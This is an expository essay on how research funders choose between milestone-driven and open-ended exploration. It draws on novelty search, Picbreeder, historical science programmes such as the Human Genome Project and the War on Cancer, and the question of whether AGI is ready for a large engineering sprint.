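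Without milestones, a funder may keep paying for a project that isn't working while better ideas go without money. A funder can set milestones and still protect exploration by guaranteeing funding for an initial period, reviewing what the team has learned at the end of it, and making go/no-go decisions only on questions that a test can settle. De Meyer and colleagues recommend similar learning milestones, and discovery-driven planning uses similar checkpoints.

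These remedies depend on the reviewer's judgement. In the DARPA model the reviewer is the programme manager, who often leaves before the work is finished. At ARPA-E, 70 percent of projects had at least one change of programme director. The National Academies found no evidence in the agency's own short-term ratings that these changes harmed the projects.

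## The argument that ambitious goals cannot be planned for

A milestone is useful only if reaching it brings a project closer to its goal. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that reaching milestones usually doesn't do this when the goal is very ambitious, so rewarding apparent progress can stop people from achieving the goal. They first made this argument about computer programs that search for solutions, and later extended it to science, education and business.

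### Deceptive goals

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) start from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, score each one, copy the best with small random changes, and repeat. The score usually measures how close a candidate is to the goal. They call a problem deceptive when following that score is unlikely to lead to a solution. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. You have to push them further in to get them out, so if you count only outward movement as progress, you stay stuck.

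Lehman and Stanley call the intermediate results that lead to a solution "stepping stones". The stepping stones to a distant goal often do not resemble it, so an algorithm that rewards resemblance to the goal discards them. A more accurate measure of resemblance can make this worse. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that such a measure gives less useful guidance as the goal becomes more ambitious.

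### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, rewards candidates for doing something new. For a robot in a maze, it works as follows:

1. The experimenter decides what counts as the robot's behaviour, in this case the place where it stops.
2. The program runs each robot and records its stopping place.
3. It scores each robot by its average distance from the *k* nearest stopping places, counting those of the current population and an archive of earlier robots. In symbols, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of x.
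4. If the score is above a set threshold, the program adds the stopping place to the archive.
5. It copies the highest-scoring robots with small changes and runs the new ones.
6. It stops if any robot happens to reach the goal.

If *k* is 2, a robot whose nearest neighbours stopped 1 and 3 units away scores 2, and one whose nearest neighbours stopped 10 and 14 units away scores 12. The second robot will have more descendants even if it ended up further from the goal.

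Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with the same algorithm rewarding closeness to the goal instead of novelty, and with one that selected robots at random. The hard maze had dead ends that led towards the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it.

| Test | Novelty search | Rewarding the goal | Random selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
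| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed, runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |
| Two-legged robot, average distance walked in 15 seconds (50 runs) | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | Not tested |

Even in the medium maze, rewarding progress toward the goal took about three times as many trials as novelty search. In the walking test, the best robot from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, while the best from the method that rewarded distance covered 6.8 metres. Early robots fall over. Scoring by distance favours a robot that lunges forward over one that swings its legs and topples, although swinging is closer to walking. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling until few are left, and after that a robot can do something new only by staying upright.

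### Picbreeder

Stanley's other main example is Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe it in *Picbreeder* as a community whose members could share images and continue evolving each other's. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), a user saw 15 similar images, clicked on the most interesting one, and got a new set of variations on it. Stanley once started from an image that resembled an alien's face and ended up with a car. He says he would never have evolved the alien himself, so he depended on a stranger who had liked it for other reasons.

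Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six images that people had bred on the site and set them as targets for the same algorithm. This time a program chose the parents by how closely they matched the target. Each run had up to 30,000 generations of 150 images.

| Target | Generations users took | Automated runs that matched it (of 20) |
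| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The ancestors of the skull looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a program looking for skulls would have discarded them.

The result is striking, but the comparison favours the users. The 74 generations, or about 1,100 images, exclude everything people tried outside the line that led to the skull. Users published at least 9,758 images over the life of the site. If each took about 20 generations of 15 images, users looked at roughly 3 million, close to the 4.5 million in one automated run. They also didn't have to find a skull. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch, and they say that Picbreeder's real achievement is to produce interesting images in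 general. That achievement is of little help to someone who needs one particular thing, such as a working fusion reactor.

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, note that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its error, works well on known Picbreeder images when someone fixes the network's structure in advance, so the failure is partly due to the search method. But how a network reaches a target may still affect what people can do with it next. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) shows that changing one number in the users' skull network can open the mouth or close an eye, while similar changes to a skull network trained by gradient descent wreck the image.

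### From images to science

Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, apply the argument to how societies fund science and educate children. They propose that "almost no prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind." According to FoAM's reading notes on the book, their examples include vacuum tubes, which engineers developed long before anyone used them in computers, and the microwave oven, which began when a radar component melted a chocolate bar in Percy Spencer's pocket.

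Stanley and Lehman want funders to give some of their money to proposals that divide expert reviewers, because agreement may only mean that a proposal repeats accepted ideas. ARPA-E's directors already tended to choose such proposals. Stanley and Lehman accept that modest goals work, meaning goals that are a single stepping stone away.

### What novelty search needs

The maze experiments support only part of this. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, novelty search went from solving the maze in almost every run to solving it in 5 of 100. A robot could now count as novel by wandering to a new patch of empty ground, without learning anything about walls. Novelty search failed because it was so easy to be different in useless ways. The size of the space does not fully explain the failure, since novelty search still did well in the enclosed maze when they described each robot's path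 with 400 numbers. Research can also produce useless novelty, as when a chemist keeps making new compounds that nobody needs.

Harder mazes also reduce the success rate. In the most deceptive maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), rewarding the goal never worked in 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded 48 times. Surprise search, which rewards robots for departing from the predicted trend, succeeded 67 times. Stanley and Lehman similarly found, across hundreds of randomly generated mazes, that novelty search and rewarding the goal both eventually failed as the mazes got harder, but rewarding the goal failed sooner. Researchers still rely heavily on deceptive mazes, which *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) describes as a representative benchmark for the field.

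Novelty search also needs someone to decide which differences matter. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they stopped, and the goal was a place to stop, so their measure already contained useful knowledge about the problem. When they compared robots only by distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 runs out of 40. A fusion laboratory has no obvious equivalent of a stopping place, so its physicists would need some theory of which differences between plasma results matter.

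Successful runs in the hard maze took an average of 35,109 trials. If each trial cost $10 million, as Nelson assumed for a fighter prototype, the total would be about $350 billion.

Combining novelty with a goal avoids some of these problems. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution, then refining it by rewarding progress toward the goal. They also describe a replication by Jean-Baptiste Mouret in which novelty alone solved the maze fastest, but combining it with the goal found more exact solutions. Quality diversity methods keep the best example of each distinct kind of solution. According to Earle and colleagues, these methods helped re-create Picbreeder images that evolution toward a single target had failed to reproduce. Stanley and Lehman call hybrids imperfect because a misleading goal still misdirects the search. But a goal that misleads the early search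 can still be useful near a solution, where the refinement happens.

### Language models as Picbreeder users

People on Picbreeder could tell which images were interesting, an ability that novelty search lacks. To test whether AI could make this judgment, Earle and colleagues replaced the users with vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. In each session, the model, usually Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose images for 20 generations and published one with a title, then started again from the shared archive. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions, and the team repeated it six times. In one version, the model was given a different personality for each session, drawn from a list of up to 1,000.

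| Who chose the images | Match to common objects | Visual variety | Variety of meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Model with no added personality | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

Higher values are better in every column. Without added personalities, the model's output was barely more varied than chance, because it kept returning to the same images and publishing dozens of near-copies. When the team gave it a memory of its last ten steps, several archives filled up with images of soda can tops. Replacing a quarter of its choices with random ones increased variety with little loss of recognisable images.

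With 1,000 personalities, the model nearly matched the human users on all three measures. But 10 to 20 percent of its images were busy patterns that nobody could interpret, and these probably helped raise its score for variety of meaning. The measure had the same weakness as the maze without outer walls. People also made bigger leaps between images. One line of human images went from a face to an eye, a frog and a car, while a line from the model went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and a car.

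Earle and colleagues' results suggest that removing the goal isn't enough, and that open search depends on people or programs with varied and sensible tastes. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it focused more narrowly on perfecting a few forms. Earle and colleagues did not ask any of the models to produce a particular image, so the results don't show whether a goal would have made things worse.

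### Polanyi's republic of science

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, had explained in 1962 how scientists might supply such judgement without a central plan. In "The Republic of Science", he compares them to people working on a jigsaw puzzle. Giving each helper a separate share of the pieces would be useless, because few of the pieces in any share would fit together. The helpers do best if they all work in sight of one another, so that whenever someone places a piece, everyone else can look for the next step it makes possible. Under a single director, the group could take only the steps that one person could see.

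In Polanyi's account, scientists judge whether a claim is plausible, how exact and important it is, and how interesting its subject is, as well as whether it is new. Nobody can judge all of science, but each scientist can judge the neighbouring fields, and these overlapping areas of competence connect the whole. This is a better model of research than a robot rewarded for stopping somewhere new.

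Polanyi also doubted that anyone could foresee the uses of basic science. He recalled a BBC programme in January 1945 on which he and Bertrand Russell were asked what practical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of one, although the first atomic explosion was only a few months away. The story supports his view that relativity could not have been planned with its uses in mind, but the people who turned nuclear physics into a bomb were working under Groves towards a fixed goal.

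Polanyi's argument works best where scientists can see each other's results quickly and use them without permission. It applies less well to expensive shared equipment, because somebody has to choose between rival designs.

### Tracing inventions back to their sources

Three American studies tried to measure how much useful inventions owe to undirected research, and got very different answers.

| Study | What it traced | How far back | Share of undirected work |
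| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Hindsight, Department of Defense (1960s) | About 700 advances behind 20 weapon systems | Mostly 20 years | 0.3 percent |
| TRACES, for the National Science Foundation (1968) | About 340 events behind five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder | 50 years or more | 70 percent |
| Comroe and Dripps (1976) | More than 500 key articles behind ten advances in heart and lung medicine | As far as necessary | 41 percent |

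Much of the difference comes from the time window. TRACES found that undirected research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before an innovation, and that scientists had finished about 90 percent of it ten years before the innovation. Suppose an invention depends on 100 advances, 70 of them undirected. Suppose also that 7 of the undirected advances and 25 of the other 30 came in the last ten years. A study covering fifty years would put the undirected share at 70 percent, while one covering ten years would put it at 7 out of 32, or 22 percent.

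That is still far above Hindsight's figure, even though Hindsight looked back further than ten years, so the gap must also come partly from how Hindsight counted. Its teams compared each weapon with an older one and looked for the advances that made the new one better. This left out everything the two shared, including most of the physics. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who reported the results, accepted that undirected science had been immensely valuable over fifty years or more.

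The studies also used different categories. Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, both medical researchers, asked whether a scientist had been interested in a clinical problem at the time. Their 41 percent could therefore include practical work outside medicine, such as industrial chemistry. Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study in 2003 and concluded that its method was neither reliable nor repeatable. The sponsors had interests as well, since the Department of Defense wanted better weapons and the National Science Foundation existed largely to pay for basic research.

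None of the three studies can show which kind of research is the better investment. All of them started with successes and worked backwards, so they missed the undirected research that led nowhere and the directed projects that failed.

Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat avoided this problem in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017) by starting from the grants. They followed more than 365,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 8 percent led directly to a patent, and about 31 percent produced an article that a later patent cited. Basic and disease-oriented grants were about equally likely to produce such an article. This counts against dismissing basic research as useless, but it doesn't show that abandoning goals works better, because reviewers had selected all the grants for an agency with a medical mission. A patent may also cite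 an article that its inventors hardly used.

### Directed programmes and the ghetto problem

Stanley and Lehman chose the examples in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* because they ended well, a weakness the tracing studies share. A reader can just as easily list directed successes, including the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed. Their own examples also involved some directed work. Nobody invented the engine for aeroplanes, but the Wright brothers had a light one built for theirs and tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel because they wanted to fly. Bell Labs was looking for a replacement for vacuum tubes when its physicists invented the transistor.

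Stanley and Lehman can answer that these goals were only one stepping stone away by the time anyone pursued them. That may be true, but it makes their claim hard to test. A Moon landing looked extremely ambitious when Kennedy asked for one in 1961. If every goal that people aimed for and reached counts as modest afterwards, a planner can't use the theory to decide beforehand which goals to avoid.

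Richard Nelson, the economist behind the fighter example, offered a more useful distinction in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977). He asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poor city districts, such as bad schools. Politics was part of his answer, because people disagreed about what they wanted and some stood to lose from any reform. But the two problems also required different kinds of knowledge. Apollo's engineers could build on established physics, test each part, and agree on whether it had worked. Nobody knew as much about how to teach children well in a struggling school, so more money and better management could not have produced a similar success in education.

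Nelson later added that practical knowledge grows fastest where people can experiment under controlled conditions, get clear results quickly, and repeat successful methods elsewhere. A vaccine that works in a trial will usually work in another city, whereas a teaching method's success may depend on the teacher, the pupils and the school.

Nelson's difficult problems differ somewhat from those that worry Stanley and Lehman. In the hard maze, the program could measure its distance from the goal exactly, but the measurement still misled it. In a school, people may not agree on what to measure. Managing by milestones is risky in both cases, but a failing school gains little from just trying new methods if nobody can tell which ones helped.

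Directed effort therefore works better when the basic science exists, people agree on what counts as success, and tests can show whether a route is workable. It also makes sense when only one result will do. Open search works better when early progress towards the goal is a poor guide to later success, trials are cheap, and the funder would welcome many different results. It also needs people who can recognise a promising result and are free to build on it.

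Many goals have some features of each kind. Optogenetics came out of a deliberate search by Boyden and his colleagues, but it relied on microbial proteins that other scientists had studied for different reasons. If the delays in TRACES are typical, a funder with a ten-year deadline should mostly look for such results in existing research, because new undirected work would probably produce them too late.

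## Judging whether a problem is ready for a large engineering effort

A funder who prefers a directed effort still has to judge whether the science is ready for one. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) tried to work out how to make this judgement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant AI at or above human level in every cognitive domain.

They argue that a problem's readiness depends on its surface area, meaning how far it can be divided into well-defined parts that many people can work on at once. More money speeds up the work when those parts are known and separate. A problem with little surface area may instead need a series of theoretical breakthroughs, each depending on the last, and thousands of extra researchers won't produce them much faster.

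Computer designers describe a similar effect with Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and *N* times as many people share the rest, the job takes s + (1 − s)/N of its original time. If a small group would need ten years, a group a hundred times larger would need about eight years if 80 percent of the work is sequential, and about 13 months if 10 percent is.

Levin and Maas think the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and still had no bomb by 1935. Nobody would have known how to divide the money, because physicists had not yet defined problems such as separating isotopes. By 1942 they had, and the wartime programme produced a bomb in about three years.

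The comparison is plausible, but it may understate what physicists could have done with more money in 1932. They recognised fission only at the end of 1938, although Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had almost certainly split uranium in 1934 without realising it. With a larger research effort, physicists might have noticed sooner. Early spending can therefore create more chances for discovery, but nobody can schedule when the discoveries will happen.

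Levin and Maas call a massive effort a "sprint" and the period in which it could succeed a "runway". The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of American GDP at their peak, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. The Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build. Levin and Maas thought a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would be effectively beyond private companies.

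### Six indicators and three scenarios

Levin and Maas propose six signs that surface area is growing. They call the signs rough and leave the details to later research, so the measures in the last column of the table are only suggestions.

| Indicator | What it means | How someone could measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roadmapped sub-problems | The goal is clear, and solving a known list of parts would achieve it | Ask separate groups of experts to list the remaining parts, then compare the lists |
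| Production function | Planners can estimate how results improve with computing power, data or training time | Fit a curve to past results and check its forecast for the next, larger system |
| Capital intensiveness | Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights | Compare the progress of similar teams with different amounts of equipment |
| Parallelism | Each likely bottleneck has several possible solutions, and teams can work on different parts at once | Count the independent approaches to each bottleneck and the steps in the longest dependent chain |
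| Feedback speed | Teams soon learn whether an approach works | Record the typical time from starting a test to getting a usable result |
| Behaviour of key actors | Laboratories, investors and governments may act on information that outsiders lack | Track budgets and secrecy, and ask laboratory heads how they would use ten times the money |

They also describe three scenarios for AGI:

- The runway lies ahead, and the field needs more basic research to reach it. Levin and Maas considered this the most likely.
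- The field is already on the runway, because existing methods will be enough once someone adds more computing power, data and model parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training).
- There is no runway. A single cheap discovery suddenly makes AGI possible with existing technology, so a huge programme never becomes useful.

Levin and Maas thought the last scenario unlikely because the most comparable projects, such as Apollo and the Human Genome Project, had all needed large-scale engineering. But they had chosen these precedents from large engineering projects, so the precedents were almost bound to have needed it.

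### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a precise goal, to read the roughly three billion base pairs, or "letters", of human DNA. *Moonshot Science* (Casadevall and Fang, 2016) points out that biologists already knew that DNA carries heredity, understood its structure and had ways to sequence it. Even so, *Controlled anarchy* describes early doubts about whether the project was worth attempting.

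The planners of the U.S. Human Genome Project expected to spend about $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion. According to Human Genome News' *U.S. Human Genome Project 5-Year Goals* (1992), their first plan concentrated on maps and better methods rather than on sequencing the whole genome. It called for a genetic map, which orders markers by how often parents pass them on together, and a physical map with a marker about every 100,000 letters of DNA. It also aimed to cut the cost of sequencing to $0.50 a letter, or $1.5 billion for the whole genome. While the laboratories developed and tested the technology, they would sequence only 10 million letters of human DNA, about 0.3 percent of the total.

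The results in the table come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*.

| Area | Goal | Result | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic map | 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 markers | September 1994 |
| Physical map | 30,000 markers | 52,000 markers | October 1998 |
| Sequencing | 500 million letters a year, under $0.25 each | Over 1,400 million a year, under $0.09 each | November 2002 |
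| Finished sequence | 95 percent of the part containing genes | 99 percent | April 2003 |

At the final price, three billion letters would cost about $270 million, so improving the methods before sequencing in bulk saved money. The table makes the planning look a little better than it was, because the planners revised their goals. The first plan covered the years to 1995, but the U.S. Department of Energy's *Revised 5-Year Research Goals of the U.S. Human Genome Project (1993-1998)* (1993) set a 1998 deadline for the physical map.

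The project scores well on nearly all of Levin and Maas's indicators. Laboratories in different countries could sequence different stretches of DNA, adding machines produced more sequence, and reading a stretch a second time soon exposed errors. Planners could use the cost per letter to estimate how much sequence a given budget would produce.

Experts still disagreed about the route. The public project broke the genome into overlapping pieces of about 150,000 letters, mapped them, then broke each piece into small fragments and used a computer to reassemble it from their overlaps. In 1997 James Weber and Eugene Myers proposed breaking up the whole genome at once, a method called whole-genome shotgun sequencing. The next year Craig Venter announced a company, later named Celera, that would use this method to finish by 2001 for about $300 million.

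If random readings cover each letter eight times on average, they miss only e⁻⁸ of the genome, or 0.03 percent. Putting the readings in order is much harder, because about half the genome consists of repeated sequences, so a computer may join readings that belong far apart. Philip Green and other critics expected many such errors. Supporters planned to read both ends of longer fragments of known length, which would show roughly how far apart the two readings belonged.

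Both groups announced drafts in June 2000. Celera had combined the public project's data with its own, so Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston argued in 2002 that its draft did not prove the shotgun method could work alone. Myers and his colleagues disagreed. Biologists later used the method for most large genomes, but in 2004 Xinwei She and colleagues found that it lost or merged many long, nearly identical stretches. Some of the mapping may therefore have been unnecessary for a rough draft, though it helped produce an accurate final sequence. The planners could not have known this in 1990, since they lacked the cheap sequencing and computers that Celera relied on.

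### The War on Cancer

In December 1969 a campaign group founded by Mary Lasker, a wealthy advocate of medical research, bought newspaper advertisements that read "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971 and promised whatever funds were necessary for the "conquest" of the disease. PBS NewsHour's *If It's Not a War on Cancer, What Is It?* (2011) notes that he didn't call the effort a war at the signing.

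The Act's official aim was more modest than its slogans. The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* reprints a 1975 report in which Frank Rauscher, then director of the National Cancer Institute, described the goal as developing and applying ways to reduce cancer cases, illness and deaths. But the Act's most optimistic supporters had promised a cure by 1976.

Some scientists objected at the time. *Scientific opposition to the war on cancer* (Cook, 2010) quotes the cancer researcher Sol Spiegelman, who compared the plan to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, predicted "a massive expansion of well-intentioned mediocrity."

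Biologists did not yet know which genetic changes make a cell cancerous, so they could not list the parts of a cure. Feedback was also slow, because a trial may take five or ten years to show whether patients live longer. The cancer programme did best on parallelism, since researchers could study many cancers and treatments at once, but that alone could not make up for how little they knew about the underlying biology.

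The programme also put some methods into use too quickly. From 1972 it offered breast screening to more than 270,000 women, before radiologists and pathologists had enough training to interpret the results. A later review of 506 very small abnormalities found that 66 were not cancer, even in its earliest form. Almost all of those 66 women had already had treatment, usually a radical mastectomy.

Early trials also brought benefits. One trial of about 1,700 patients found that, for women whose breast cancer had not obviously spread, less drastic operations led to about the same recurrence rate after two years as radical mastectomy. Researchers later discovered cancer-causing genes. Casadevall and Fang argue that money spent on cancer also helped scientists make rapid progress against HIV later on. The first effective HIV drug was a compound that chemists had made in 1964 as a possible cancer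 treatment.

The American cancer death rate kept rising until 1991, twenty years after the Act. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Lara and Hershman, 2026) reports that it has since fallen by 34 percent, avoiding 4.8 million deaths. Better treatment and earlier detection contributed, but so did the decline in smoking, so not all of the fall can be credited to the Act. The American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) adds that five-year survival has reached 70 percent. This is weaker evidence, because finding a tumour earlier lengthens measured survival even if the patient dies on the same date. The War on Cancer failed badly as a plan for a cure by 1976, but its investment in biology and trials probably did a great deal of good.

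### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme had a much more detailed plan. Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that the agency spent just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 to develop machine intelligence. DARPA commissioned their history but never gave them full access to its records, and they finished the book after the funding stopped.

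The plan was structured as a pyramid. Chip manufacturing and other shared services formed the base, followed by faster computers and then AI software. The top level consisted of a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, thought research was too unpredictable for anyone to promise particular applications. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, insisted on them because he had to sell the programme to Congress.

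All three applications depended on expert systems, which are programs that draw conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 of them a second. The 475 rules in MYCIN, a medical system, had taken 20 person-years to write. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take about 1,260 person-years, so the planners were counting on much faster ways to write them.

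Gwern argues in *ARPA and SCI* that the necessary hardware arrived but the expert systems never scaled up. The number of possible combinations grew too fast, and the programs could not cope with raw images or sound. DARPA began withdrawing support from general-purpose expert systems about four years into the programme. The programme's vehicles were slow and handled small changes in the road poorly.

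Other parts did better. Speech recognition met or exceeded its targets, and computers with many parallel processors became practical. The programme also supported MOSIS, a service that let students and researchers turn a chip design into a working chip within about two months for a few hundred dollars. Gwern traces today's self-driving cars partly to the disappointing vehicles of the 1980s.

Roland and Shiman conclude that managers can coordinate a complex system when its components exist or are within reach, as Apollo's were. Strategic Computing's managers had to connect components that nobody had invented yet.

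Levin and Maas cite the programme as a case in which DARPA wrongly thought it was on the runway. But their indicators might not have exposed the mistake in 1983. The programme had a list of linked sub-problems, several rival computer designs to develop in parallel, and a plausible case that better hardware would produce better AI. The list was wrong about expert systems, and checking the indicators can't reveal such an error if the experts who check them share the mistaken belief. Building one much larger expert system early to see whether it still worked would have been more useful.

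Japan began its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build parallel computers that could reason by logical inference. Machine translation was one of its main motives. According to Roland and Shiman, the project improved Japan's computing infrastructure, but the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the following decade. Gwern says that most Western evaluations call it a failure, or at least not a very productive investment.

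Japan's announcement also alarmed Congress and gave American researchers an argument for more money. The US government was partly reacting to Japan's, so the two programmes were not independent evidence that AI was ready.

### What AI investment reveals

Levin and Maas relied on their sixth indicator to judge the state of AI in 2020. No AI laboratory then had a multibillion-dollar annual budget, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $1 billion over several years. Levin and Maas reasoned that these companies would have invested far more if anyone could have made a convincing case that a sprint could achieve AGI.

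They have since done so. "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026" (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies plan to spend 77 percent more on capital projects than in 2025. The $725 billion total is about nine times the $80 billion sprint, and private companies are paying for it.

The two figures measure different things. Much of the $725 billion will pay for data centres that run existing AI products, ordinary cloud services and advertising, and Amazon's share also covers warehouses. The companies also duplicate one another's work because they are competing. But if only 11 percent of the money went towards more capable AI, that spending would match the $80 billion.

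This spending shows that AI development has become capital-intensive and that companies know how to use very large budgets. Laboratories had already found in 2020 that a language model's prediction errors fall fairly regularly as its size, data and computing power increase, so they can partly predict what additional resources will achieve. But lower prediction error is only a proxy for general intelligence, and the trend can't show whether some ability will require a new idea.

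Companies also have good reasons to invest even if AGI is far away, because current AI earns money and they fear losing customers to rivals. Suppose someone starts with a 40 percent belief that AGI is within reach of a sprint, and thinks companies would have a 90 percent chance of investing if it were. If companies would also have a 60 percent chance of investing when it wasn't, seeing them invest raises that belief only to 50 percent. If that chance were 10 percent instead, the belief would rise to 86 percent. The first case seems closer to the truth, since companies already sell profitable AI products.

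A lack of funding is also weak evidence that a problem is not ready. If more computing power and refinements of current methods do lead to AGI, the field may already have been ready for a large engineering effort in 2020, when the money was missing. In that case, investors had simply not recognised the opportunity, a possibility that Levin and Maas allowed for.

Governments could also misread the signal. Levin and Maas warn that a state that thinks a rival could sprint to AGI may start its own sprint first, even if it doubts the science is ready. Fear would then spread heavy spending from one country to the other, much as it did between Japan and the United States in the 1980s.

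Knowing what each increase in spending has bought would be more informative. Cheaper answers to questions that AI could already handle are weak evidence of how much basic research remains. If larger budgets repeatedly overcome problems that researchers had named in advance as fundamental obstacles, that is much better evidence of growing surface area. AI laboratories' published target dates could be checked in a similar way.

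### How hindsight distorts the comparison

Casadevall and Fang argue that large efforts succeed when scientists already understand the basic science. Because they knew how each of their examples had turned out, the rule looks easier to apply than it is. In archive footage shown by Retro Report, the cancer doctor John Burchenal told ABC News in February 1971 that the situation had never been "quite so ready to pop." Kahn and his colleagues thought AI was ready in 1983. Some biologists doubted the genome project, but it succeeded.

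The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in 1975. He gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated the reported outcome as more likely than the rest did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Someone who knows that a programme failed will tend to think the missing science was obvious and remember the critics who were right.

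Famous cases also raise the selection problem again, because nobody knows whether the programmes that funders rejected as premature would have worked. Whether a programme seems successful also depends on when it is judged. In 1975 the War on Cancer had delivered little of what it promised, and in 1993 DARPA's self-driving vehicle looked like a dead end.

Planners can reduce these distortions by recording, before a programme starts, how they judge each indicator and what result would change their minds. They should do the same for proposals they reject. For AI, this would mean writing down now which obstacles they expect a larger budget to overcome, and by when, before the results of the 2026 spending are known.

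## Plans for building artificial general intelligence

In October 2009, 13 researchers met at the University of Tennessee, hoping to agree on a series of milestones leading from the AI of the time to human-level AI. Adams, Arel and colleagues published the result in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They defined AGI as a system with the broad range of general intelligence found in humans. As a practical goal, they adopted a proposal by Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, that such a system should be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay.

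### Why the 2009 workshop produced no route

The participants began without an agreed starting point or destination. People working on deep learning or robots that develop like children usually wanted perception and movement first, and language and reasoning later. People working on logic often started with language and reasoning, so any fixed order would have favoured somebody's approach.

"Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence" placed seven tests on a landscape with two axes, a child's individual development and the child's growing engagement with other people and their culture. The tests were to learn unfamiliar video games, take part in a preschool, pass school reading assessments, understand stories and scenes, study in a high school class, make coffee in a stranger's house, and do ordinary paid jobs. Researchers could take shortcuts on some of them. In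 the high school test, for example, hidden people could transcribe speech for the system, so that a team could study learning before anyone had solved speech recognition.

Adams and colleagues warned that a developer might pass a long list of tasks by combining separate narrow programs, one for each task, so they preferred broad families of tasks. They also suggested that a system covering 50 percent of their 14 areas of competence in several scenarios would be very substantial progress, and that one covering 90 percent would have nearly reached the goal.

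Coverage can be a poor guide to progress toward Nilsson's goal, because most jobs need several abilities together. Suppose each job needs five of the 14 areas, chosen at random. A system that covers seven areas could do only 1 percent of jobs, one that covers 11 could do 23 percent, and one that covers 13 could do 64 percent. Real jobs aren't random combinations, but the example shows how a system can cover half the areas and still be unable to do almost any job.

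Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, report that the organisers were disappointed that participants had tended to advocate roadmaps that suited their own research. The organisers eventually compared human-level AI to a mountain with many paths, where nobody can tell which is easiest before reaching the top.

### Models and maps in place of a roadmap

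In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, argued that researchers should model what drives progress in AI. He complained that the 5-, 10- and 15-year milestones in technology roadmaps often seemed to be based on intuition. He cited evidence that quantitative forecasts generally do better than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts better than long-term ones.

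Brundage's model would start with hardware and software. Faster chips let an existing program do better or finish sooner, and they let researchers run more experiments. Better software can also spread the work over more chips. He cites Katja Grace's finding that, in several areas, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much improvement as better hardware. A forecaster who considered only hardware would have missed a third to a half of the gains in those areas.

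The model would also include research effort and the help that people give a system. Other things being equal, Brundage counted a result as more progress if the system needed less human tuning to achieve it. The model would also have to estimate how hard it is to combine abilities, since having one program that sees well and another that writes well is not the same as having one program that does both. Brundage did not build the model, and he left later researchers to find the data.

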